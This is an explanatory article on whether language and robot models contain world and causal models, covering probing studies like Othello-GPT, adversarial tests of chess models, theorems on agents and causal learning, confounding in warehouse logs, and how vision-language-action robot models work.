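Suppose a story mentions that Ana put the last clean glass in the left-hand cupboard. Two pages later she is thirsty, and the text reads "she opened the". A good predictor should give "left" a higher probability than "right", which requires some record of where the glass is. The same applies to stories about moving house, chess games and chemical spills. According to this argument, a network that predicts all of them well can hardly avoid representing what they describe.

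Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, put the argument in mathematical form. Let h be the text so far and z the situation behind it, which the model cannot see directly. Then

p(next token | h) = Σ_z p(next token | z, h) × p(z | h)

The last factor is a belief about the situation, much like the kitchen robot's belief about whether the glass is full. Kamel and colleagues conclude that a model that predicts well must carry at least the information in p(z | h). That seems too strong, because the equation holds for any probabilities, and a network can get the left side right without calculating the right side. The network also needs only the facts about the situation that affect the wording. For example, writers often mention which cupboard a glass is in, but hardly ever how far an elbow sticks out.

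In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) goes further and argues that every language model already is a world model of a restricted kind. Its state is the text so far, its only action is to add a token, and the next state is the text with that token added. This is formally correct, but this transition predicts nothing about the kitchen. Adding the words "the glass fell" produces a text with those words in it, whatever happens to the glass. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that everything the model has learned is in how it chooses the next token.

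Dubois's more substantial claim is that LeCun confuses a model's interface with its representation. The input and output are tokens, but the model's activations, the numbers it computes in between, may describe the situation the tokens are about, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Othello-GPT and the taxi routes

The best-known test used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes made few errors. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that even linear probes, the simplest kind, work well if they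 classify discs as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. Dubois gives their accuracy as over 99%.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Kenneth Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probe's output would show a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT used its representation of the board to predict moves.

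Similar probes have since recovered chessboards from chess-trained models, and places and dates from the language model Llama 2. Kamel and colleagues extended the method to poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. They trained a small model on over two million simulated hands. A linear probe identified the type of hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a two-layer probe with about 98%. Another probe estimated the player's chance of winning, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the chances from simulations. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the probes did best on the network's first few layers, which are closest to the raw list of cards, and a two-layer probe can itself do part of the computation needed to recognise a pair. Kamel and colleagues also report no test like the editing of Othello-GPT's board.

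Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that good predictions can be misleading evidence of a world model. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through New York, based on taxi trips. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and could produce valid routes between new pairs of points. The researchers then checked whether the models' outputs fitted any single street map. Two routes that end at the same junction, with the same destination still ahead, should allow the same continuations, but the models often treated them differently. The map the researchers reconstructed from the outputs included streets that do not exist and could not be built, some of which passed over other streets.

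The incoherent map mattered when a model had to leave the expected route. When Vafa and colleagues forced occasional detours onto other legal streets, models trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination. Models trained on random routes coped better, probably because their training data covered more of the city's less-used streets. A language model may therefore give good directions most of the time but lack a map that would help it get around a closed road.

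### Attacking chess models with legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, deliberately looked for such failures. They call a model sound if the move it rates most likely is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. One counterexample shows that a model is unsound, so they built opponents to find counterexamples in chess.

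They trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess programs. The models trained on the largest sets, which had 8 to 16 million games, chose legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

In each attack, the opponent played White and the model played Black, starting from 1,000 openings in the training data. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against this opponent, the model trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction eventually made an illegal move in 97% of games, and none of the 24 models was sound.

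The model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess held up better at first, with the strongest opponent succeeding in just under 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model was steering play towards familiar positions, so they replaced the openings with random legal ones that were not in the training data. The opponent then succeeded in 67% of games after 10 random moves by each player, and in 86% after 30. This supports LeCun's complaint about questions that models were not trained on. Many of the models also became suddenly unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the longest in the training data, although the rules of chess do not depend on a game's length.

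Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes to recover the board, then built an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. This was a poor way to cause illegal moves. For the models with the most training data, over 80% of the illegal moves it did cause were already illegal on the probe's board. The network therefore contained the information needed to rule out those moves but produced them anyway. In a further test, adjusting the last layer to improve the probe and adjusting it to improve the next move were almost unrelated tasks.

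This does not refute the work on Othello-GPT, because the probes took their input from the last layer, where a network may already have finished using the board, and the models were small and of a single design. Still, a probe that recovers the board accurately appears to be weak evidence that the model's moves will be consistent with the board. An engineer who found the plates' position encoded in a robot's activations would also have to check that changing the encoded position changes what the robot does.

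### Language models as simulators

Chess and taxi models learn from lists of moves and turns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly by training them to simulate an environment. The model receives the history and an agent's latest action, such as "open drawer 2", and writes what happens next. This is action-conditioned prediction, as in a world model for robots, but with text instead of camera images.

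The researchers used five text environments: household tasks, school science experiments, text adventures, online shopping and calls to software tools. For each of the first four, they collected 40,000 to 70,000 trajectories with GPT-4o as the agent, including its failures. They then further trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on these data. A prediction counted as correct if it exactly matched the environment's response.

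Without this extra training, the best of the larger commercial models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted 65% of household responses correctly, and 77% after it had seen three examples. LeCun's claim that almost no agents can predict the results of their actions is therefore too strong, at least for environments made of text. Some of the improvement from three examples probably came from learning the expected wording. With the extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model got the following results:

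| Environment | Next response exactly right | Success of replayed plans relative to real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 99.9% | 96% |
| Science experiments | 98.6% | 91% |
| Text adventures | 70.6% | 92% |
| Online shopping | 79.1% | 67% |
| Software tools | 48.9% | not tested |

The last column measures whether errors build up. Various agents completed whole tasks inside the simulator, and the researchers replayed their actions in the original environment. In the household tasks, these actions succeeded 96% as often as when the agents worked in the original environment directly, so errors did not grow exponentially there. In the shopping environment, the simulator had to generate search results, and the simulated shops diverged from the real one. When the researchers supplied the real search results at the start, this relative success rate rose from 56% to nearly 100% for the GPT-4o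 agent.

The simulator was also less reliable for agents whose behaviour differed from that in its training data. In the science experiments, replayed plans from the weaker GPT-4o mini succeeded only 49% as often as real ones when the simulator had learned from 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories. This rose to 81% when it had learned from the same number of trajectories from four agents. Robot world models trained only on skilled operators may have the same problem with clumsy movements, whose results an engineer most needs to predict.

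Li and colleagues also used the simulator as a safety check. In the shopping environment an agent cannot undo a purchase, so they let it simulate the checkout first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%. For several agents, though, 50 checks worked worse than two or four.

These are world models by the definition used here, because they predict what follows an action. But the household simulator received a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed drawers, and the environment's programmers had already decided which facts mattered. For example, predicting the response "you open drawer 2" requires no estimate of friction. The general-purpose language models also did much worse than the specially trained ones, so next-token prediction on ordinary text had given them only part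 of what they needed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) continues this approach with a language model developed specifically to simulate the environments software agents work in, and reports that the model improves agents' performance on several tests.

### The theorem that capable agents contain world models

*Qwen-AgentWorld* justifies its approach partly by citing *General agents contain world models*, in which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent's behaviour determines a world model if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks. They were responding to an old argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can react to what it senses without representing anything.

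The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The agent has failure rate d if, for every goal up to that depth, it succeeds at least (1 − d) times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be one of the true transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ with

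|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a jug slides when a robot gives it a gentle push. We ask the robot to return to the same position and push ten times, and let it choose between two ways to succeed. It can aim for the jug to slide at most r times, or for it to slide more than r times. Each option requires a different first action, so we learn its choice immediately and don't need to wait for the pushes. The robot cannot influence how often the jug slides, so it should choose whichever outcome is more likely. If the true probability is 0.3, the best choices are:

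| r | Chance of at most r slides | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 4 |

The choice switches at r = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. A robot that did not know how often the jug slides could not switch at the right value of r. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, so its switch gives only a range for P, and a larger n narrows that range.

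Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues proved, however, that if an agent only needs to reach its goal with its next action, even perfect performance reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it had to choose between two grips, it would pick the same one whether they succeeded 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%.

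### Rare hazards

An agent with n = 101 and d = 0.1 handles goals with 101 sub-goals at least 90% as well as the best possible agent. For an event with P = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. The agent's policy must therefore reflect that the true probability is roughly between 0.43 and 0.57.

Now suppose a certain grip makes a glass slip once in a thousand times, so P = 0.001. The bound is √(0.001998 / 90), or about 0.0047. This is smaller, but it is almost five times the probability itself, so an estimate of zero falls within it. The either-or goals don't reveal the hazard because there is a 90% chance that the glass never slips in 100 grips. The best bet is therefore on no slips, just as it would be if slipping were impossible. A household robot that fetched 50 glasses a day could be this competent, not know about the hazard and break a glass about every 20 days.

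With the same failure rate, the bound shrinks to 0.001 only when n is about 2,200, and to 0.0001 when n is about 222,000. Richens and colleagues note that such an agent need not learn low-probability transitions, but they still suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe. That could work for common events, but the theorem gives the least assurance about rare accidents, which are the main thing a safety engineer would want to check.

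Breakage also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that every state is reachable from every other, which means an agent can always return and try again. A household robot that breaks a glass cannot return to the state in which the glass was whole.

### Random policies and partial observation

A real robot does not see the full state, and many policies choose actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. If an agent has a failure rate below one half for goals of depth 2m + 1, which allow m repetitions of the action, the error is at most

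√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d) )

The failure rate has to be below one half because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. With depth 101 and d = 0.1 again, the bound is about 0.12 for P = 0.5 and about 0.037 for P = 0.001, and the latter is about 37 times the probability of the hazard. Cifuentes also proved that agents whose choices are not random only need to be competent at choosing between two sequences of sub-goals, which is a much smaller set of goals than in the original theorem.

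Oddly, as Cifuentes discusses, the extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can tell that it has reached them. An agent can satisfy such a goal by moving at random for as long as necessary, so only the first choice between the two options takes any knowledge. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to finish quickly. Both concerns apply to a robot that has one minute to reach a goal defined by what its camera shows.

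### What the theorem does not show

The theorem applies to a language model only if the model acts as an agent and meets the competence condition. Predicting text well does not meet that condition. An agent that completes long programming tasks comes closer, but its success would imply a world model of files and programs, without showing whether the agent knows physical facts such as how plates fall.

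The theorem also doesn't show that anyone can read the model inside the network. The method recovers one probability at a time by offering the agent many artificial goals. Even the test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 possible transitions. A household robot's environment would have far more, and the robot's designers would first have to decide what counts as a state.

The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues write that they prove only that the policy encodes one. The policy could be a huge table of good responses that someone else calculated, and the same queries would recover the same probabilities from it. The theorem is therefore compatible with LeCun's objection that pure language models do not search.

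Finally, the recovered model covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it need not show which parts of the world cause others. Suppose the state includes whether a kettle is heating and whether its light is on, and the two always change together. The transition probabilities are the same whether the heating causes the light or the light causes the heating. A robot can make tea without this causal information, but needs it if somebody replaces the kettle with one whose light is broken. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that agents that adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

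## What does a causal model add to a model that predicts well?

As the thin-glasses example showed, a model can predict a robot's logs accurately and still recommend the more dangerous of two actions. A causal model represents each action separately from the circumstances that led to it, so its user can work out the action's own effect.

### A warehouse where slow robots have more collisions

Suppose half of a warehouse's aisles are crowded, and its robots make as many trips through crowded aisles as through empty ones. They drive slowly on 90% of trips through crowded aisles and on 10% of trips through empty ones. The logs of 20,000 trips look like this:

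| Aisle | Speed | Trips | Collisions | Collisions per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Slow | 9,000 | 36 | 4 |
| Crowded | Fast | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Empty | Slow | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | Fast | 9,000 | 18 | 2 |

Slow trips had 37 collisions in 10,000, and fast trips had 28 in 10,000. A predictor fitted only to speed and collisions will therefore rate fast trips as safer. That rating is correct for trips like those in the logs, because a fast trip there probably went through an empty aisle.

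But if a manager follows the predictor and orders every robot to drive fast, half of the fast trips will go through crowded aisles. The collision rate will be 6 per 1,000 trips, so the next 20,000 trips will have about 120 collisions instead of 65. If the manager orders every robot to drive slowly, the rate will be 2.5 per 1,000, or about 50 collisions. Slow driving is safer in both kinds of aisle. It looks dangerous only because the robots mostly drive slowly in crowded aisles, where collisions are common, which makes crowding a confounder. Logging 20 million trips would not help, because it would only make the same two misleading averages more precise.

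### Structural causal models and the adjustment formula

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by four things: the variables it explains, background variables that come from outside it, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A model of the warehouse has three functions:

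- Crowding: C ← U_C
- Speed: S ← f(C, U_S)
- Collision: Y ← g(C, S, U_Y)

Each arrow means the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the other way round. The U terms are the background variables. For example, U_S might include an urgent order that makes a robot hurry through a crowded aisle, and U_Y might include a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

The intervention do(S = fast) replaces the second line with S ← fast and leaves the other two unchanged. Crowding still affects collisions but no longer affects speed. A randomised trial does the same thing physically by setting the speed by coin toss.

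The logs and the intervention lead to different averages of the same four collision rates:

P(Y | S) = Σ_c P(Y | S, c) P(c | S)

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, c) P(c)

The second line is the adjustment formula, also called backdoor adjustment. It weights each kind of aisle by how common it is overall, whereas the first line weights it by how common it is among trips at that speed. For fast trips, the first line gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the second gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. For slow trips, the first line gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 and the second gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

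To use the formula, the analyst needs a record of crowding and enough trips at both speeds in both kinds of aisle. The analyst must also know that crowding affects speed, which the table doesn't show. Adjusting for every available variable can give the wrong answer. For example, if the logs also record hard braking, comparing only trips with the same amount of braking would hide part of the harm speed does, because driving fast causes hard braking.

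The best action can also differ from case to case. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps these people and harms the rest, so the doctors save more patients than they would by treating everyone or no one.

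### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels:

| Level | Question | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X tell us about Y? | How often did logged fast trips end in a collision? |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if we set X? | How often will robots collide if we make them all drive fast? |
| Counterfactual | What would Y have been if X had been different, given what happened? | This robot drove fast and hit a pallet. Would it have hit the pallet at low speed? |

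With a complete structural causal model, anyone can answer a counterfactual question in three steps. They use what happened to infer the background variables, for example that a person stepped out two metres ahead of the robot, then change the action, and then recalculate the result with the same background variables. The answer to an intervention question is instead an average over everything that might happen on a future trip. Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that even controlled experiments cannot answer counterfactual questions about the past, because nobody can give a patient a drug and then rerun the same events without it.

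Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this limit is general, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. Data from one level almost never settle every question at the next, because for almost any structural causal model there is another that agrees with it on every fact at the first level but disagrees at the next. Here "almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

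There are no exceptions between the first two levels. A single hidden factor, such as the day's orders, could always explain the warehouse logs by determining crowding, speed and collisions. A model with this factor would produce exactly the same logs, but speed would have no effect on collisions, so the rate would stay at 3.25 per 1,000 whatever speed the manager ordered.

To explain the step from the second level to the third, the researchers compare two imaginary worlds. In the first, half of all patients recover with or without a treatment, and the other half die either way. In the second, half recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. In both worlds, a perfect trial would find a 50% recovery rate in the treated and untreated groups alike. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first world, and would have recovered without the treatment in the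 second.

The theorem applies to inference from data without further assumptions. An analyst who knows which variables affected the robots' speed can use the adjustment formula to get from the first level to the second. But that knowledge must come from outside the logs, such as from an experiment or the robot's source code.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Robots that learn by copying people have a related problem. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera shows the dashboard, the network can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing triggers it to brake. If the camera doesn't show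 the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

Causal confusion means that a policy relies on inputs that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them. A typical symptom is that a policy with more information does worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-out driving better, so a test on recordings would have favored it. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the numbers varied a lot.

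"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then experimenting to find which inputs it should use. The program either tries different sets of inputs and compares the rewards, or asks the expert what to do in situations where those sets lead to different actions. In two simple control tasks, it found the true causes within tens of episodes. The researchers had planted the misleading input themselves, and they left realistic driving to future work.

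Later methods need less experimentation. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that learn to repeat their own previous action. Its method can work from recordings alone because it targets only that one misleading input. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary only the system's starting state, which engineers can usually control, and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. They tested this on two simple control systems.

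Current robots still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Vision-language-action models often barely change their behavior when an instruction's wording changes. According to the paper, each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another case. The general remedy, repeatedly asking an expert what to do during training, is expensive. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame covariate shift, meaning that a policy's own actions take it into situations that are rare in the recordings. The two explanations overlap, since a policy that brakes only when the dashboard light is on fails because the dashboard looks different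 when the policy drives than when the expert does.

### When world models learn the effects of actions

An action-conditioned world model learns p(s′ | h, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the history h and the action a. A planner needs p(s′ | h, do(a)), because it sets the action itself. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves that the two probabilities are equal if the history contains everything the recorded policy used to choose its actions, apart from pure chance, and if that policy sometimes tried each action in each situation.

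An agent that gathers its own experience can easily meet the first condition, because it chooses its actions from its own observations, which engineers can log in full. If the warehouse robots set their speed according to what their cameras show, a world model that receives the same images can learn the rates of 4 and 10 per 1,000 for crowded aisles without a diagram of causes.

Yang and colleagues stress that hidden facts about the world do not by themselves cause confounding. Suppose some floors are slippery and neither the robot nor its operator can tell which. The model then learns the correct average over slippery and dry floors. But if the operator sees wet patches that the recording leaves out, and slows down for them, the model will associate slow driving with skidding.

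*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that failing either the first condition or the second, on coverage, can by itself make the effects of actions impossible to determine from logs. In the setting it studies, one well-chosen experiment is enough to identify the real environment among the possible ones. This is a strong reason to let robots experiment, at least where a failed attempt does no harm.

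Ordinary video meets neither condition reliably because it contains no record of actions. Zhu notes that a predictor without an action input averages over the behaviour in its data. Some developers try to fill the gap with latent actions, variables that a network infers from changes between frames. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes them as a way to get from passive video to control. However, inferring that a hand moved left does not reveal why the person moved it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that skilled people choose actions that already suit the scene, so a video model can reproduce the usual outcome while ignoring the command it receives.

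In recordings of the block-pushing task Push-T, an expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model trained on them can predict the next frame without using the action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this failure by giving models new goals in the same environments, such as avoiding the block. The individual positions and actions were familiar, but the combinations were rare in training. The paper found broad failures in both the three JEPA-style models and the two generative models it tested.

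Nam and colleagues also trained predictors on the true positions of the objects, to separate dynamics from vision. These predictors worked well for new goals that only involved moving through free space. When the new goal required contact with objects, their prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand, so poor vision cannot explain all of the failures. Nam and colleagues also replaced the recorded action with other actions while keeping the state fixed. The models' predictions changed less where the experts' behaviour had been most predictable. This is consistent with the models having partly learned what experts do, though a small change in a prediction can sometimes be correct.

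*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed recent papers on generative world models and found that few checked the effects of interventions.

### Why robust agents must learn causes

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions after a large enough range of changes.

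Suppose a scheduling program decides before each warehouse trip whether to reserve a repair slot. A slot costs $5 and saves $1,000 if the robot collides, so the program should reserve one when the chance of a collision is above 5 per 1,000. If the manager then orders all robots to drive fast, a program that relies on the logs predicts 2.8 collisions per 1,000 trips and reserves no slots. The true rate is 6 per 1,000, so it should reserve a slot for every trip where it has no information about the aisle. The program can choose correctly under this change and many others only if it models how crowding, speed and collisions affect each other.

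The proof finds the point at which the program changes its decision. Suppose experimenters set the aisle to empty and the speed to fast, force a collision with probability r, and tell the program all of this. A good program starts reserving slots when r reaches about 3 per 1,000. Its threshold is a total collision risk of 5 per 1,000, so it must be treating the ordinary collision rate under these conditions as about 2 per 1,000, which is the rate in the table. Similar experiments on other variables recover the remaining probabilities and show which variables affect which.

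The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine its reward. This is true of reserving a repair slot but not of driving the robot.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows what has changed and decides well without retraining.
- It does so for every mixture of "local interventions", which set or shift a variable without regard to the others. These must cover all the relevant variables, including ones the agent does not observe.

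If the agent's decisions are optimal, the experiments recover the causal model exactly, except in rare, finely tuned environments. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

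No real robot comes close to meeting the condition on changes, so the theorem does not show that current robots contain causal models. The first assumption also rules out most robot tasks. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop it. The 2025 theorem on general agents does cover agents that act, but it recovers only transition probabilities. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses the assumption that the agent knows what has changed. Its planner keeps probabilities for the state of the world and for which change has occurred.

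If the training data fit two causal models, and the best decision after some change depends on which model is correct, no training method can guarantee good decisions after that change. A developer who promises that a robot will work well in new warehouses therefore has to explain where the robot's causal information came from.

### Finding causal variables in pixels

The warehouse example starts with a list of variables, but a camera supplies only pixels. No single pixel represents crowding, and changing one pixel is not a useful intervention. Causal representation learning aims to learn latent variables that correspond to the separate causes behind the data.

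De Haan and colleagues needed such variables because their method switches inputs off one at a time. For video games, they used an autoencoder whose training encourages each number in the latent state to represent a separate feature. To test whether separation mattered, they applied a random rotation to the three input numbers of a simple control task, which mixed the numbers together without removing any information. The average reward still fell from −137 to −145 when the program experimented by acting, and from −140 to −165 when it queried the expert. The guarantee that Klindt and colleagues proved for LeJEPA would not solve this problem, because it ensures only that LeJEPA recovers the true variables up to such a rotation.

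A fixed causal graph does not suit a table where objects come and go and the contacts between them change. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a gripper pushes a red block, which hits a blue one. If the robot grasps the red block instead, the causal link between the blocks may disappear. Their model therefore generates a new causal graph for each possible action.

It is not clear how much an explicit causal graph helps. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without one on matched training data. The graph made no direct difference to the models' errors when they could observe everything, but it helped when part of the environment was hidden or the layout changed. The paper calls it "practically intractable" to learn robust causal representations from low-level sensors with few interventions. For now, engineers probably gain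 more from recording varied actions, and the reasons for them, than from adding a causal graph to a model trained on poor logs.

### Language models and causal questions

Text, unlike a robot's logs, contains information from all three levels. The sentence "the patients who were assigned the drug died more often" reports the result of an intervention, and an accident report may contain a counterfactual. The hierarchy theorem therefore does not prevent a language model from learning causal facts by predicting text. But the model could learn to repeat such facts without being able to derive new ones. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models had achieved the best results on causal reasoning benchmarks, and that researchers disagreed about whether this was genuine causal reasoning.

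*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes an exception to the hierarchy. It treats the program that generates the text as the causal system. If we condition only on the variable at the start of this process, all three levels give the same probabilities. This helps researchers work out how a model would have answered a different prompt, but it has no bearing on whether the model understands what makes robots collide.

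### Counterfactuals in accident investigation

After an accident, investigators want to know whether a different action would have prevented it. Suppose a robot drove fast through a crowded aisle and hit something. Even a perfect trial in crowded aisles would show only how often robots collide at each speed, such as 10 times per 1,000 trips at high speed and 4 at low speed.

If every trip that would end in a collision at low speed would also end in one at high speed, slow driving would have prevented 6 out of 10 fast collisions. But slow robots might collide on different trips, for instance because people walk into them from behind. If no trip would end in a collision at both speeds, slow driving would have prevented all 10. The chance that it would have prevented this particular collision is therefore between 60% and 100%, and more trials of the same kind cannot narrow that range.

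Facts about the accident can help show whether a lower speed would have prevented it. Suppose the recordings show that a pallet fell 1.5 metres in front of the robot, which needs 2 metres to stop at high speed and 0.5 metres at low speed. At low speed, it would have stopped in time. Investigators still have to decide exactly what they are comparing, because a robot that had driven slowly all along would have been further away when the pallet fell.

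A learned world model can help when there is no simple formula like the one for stopping distance. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) combines the model's predictions with what actually happened:

estimated outcome = observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

Suppose a world model predicted that a robot would clear a shelf by 10 cm, but the robot cleared it by only 2 cm because the floor sloped. The model predicts that a wider turn would clear the shelf by 25 cm. Subtracting the 8 cm lost to the slope gives an estimate of 17 cm for the wider turn on the same floor. This estimate doesn't require measuring the slope, because the observed result already includes its effect.

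The researchers tested this on images from four simulators that could rerun events with the same hidden disturbance. Ordinary predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, and the corrected ones explained 86–96%. In 35–69% of events, the method also found an action that would have reached the goal. A planner that had the true simulator but did not know the outcome did so in 14–23%, so in this test knowing the outcome helped more than having a perfect simulator.

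The method works when the action and the disturbance act like separate forces over a short time. It can fail when objects collide or when the disturbance changes how strongly the machine responds to commands. Suppose a robot brakes gently, and the model predicts that it will stop after 4 metres. The brake is worn and has only half its normal effect, so the robot hits a shelf 3.8 metres away, which gives way without slowing it, and stops after 4.5 metres. The model predicts 3 metres for hard braking, so the formula gives 4.5 + 3 − 4 = 3.5 metres, and the investigators blame the software for braking too gently. But the robot would have travelled 5 metres without braking, and hard braking with the worn brake would have shortened that by only 1 metre instead of 2, so the robot would have stopped after 4 metres and still hit the shelf. *Counterfactual World Models* shows that logs can sometimes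 reveal a fault of this kind, because results vary more under some commands than under others, but that they can never rule one out, so the investigators would have to test the brake.

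## How do today's robot models turn images and instructions into movement?

Most leading robot models are either vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network trained on images and text, or world-action models, which usually start from a video generator. Developers start from text, images and video because they have few recordings of robots at work. Both kinds of model learn mainly by copying recorded movements, so both can develop the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described.

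### The shortage of robot data

People usually record robot demonstrations by controlling a real robot remotely (teleoperation), which is slow and requires expensive equipment. The large DROID dataset contains more than 50,000 such demonstrations, all recorded with the same type of robot arm, according to Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* lists the training data for Cosmos 3 as 767 million images, 348 million videos and only 8 million action samples, some of which come from driving and human movement.

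*Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?*, by the investor charlottexia, quotes the roboticist Ken Goldberg on a 100,000-year "data gap" between robotics and today's language and vision models. Generalist AI has made one of the biggest attempts to narrow this gap. According to The Robot Report, it trained its model GEN-1 from scratch on half a million hours, or about 57 years, of real-world data. Generalist could collect so much because it recorded people wearing low-cost devices and did not need a robot for every hour of data.

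### Vision-language-action models: π0.7

The American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced its VLA π0.7 in April 2026. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes two connected networks. The larger, called the backbone, is Google's open model Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters and accepts text and images. The smaller, called the action expert, has 860 million parameters and produces the movements.

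The backbone receives a written prompt, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, with up to six past frames from each. The action expert uses the backbone's activations to produce an action chunk, a sequence of 50 motor commands. On most of the company's robots, this is one second of motion. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new chunk based on newer images. If a glass starts to slip just after the model receives the latest images, the robot cannot respond until the next chunk, a few tenths of a second later.

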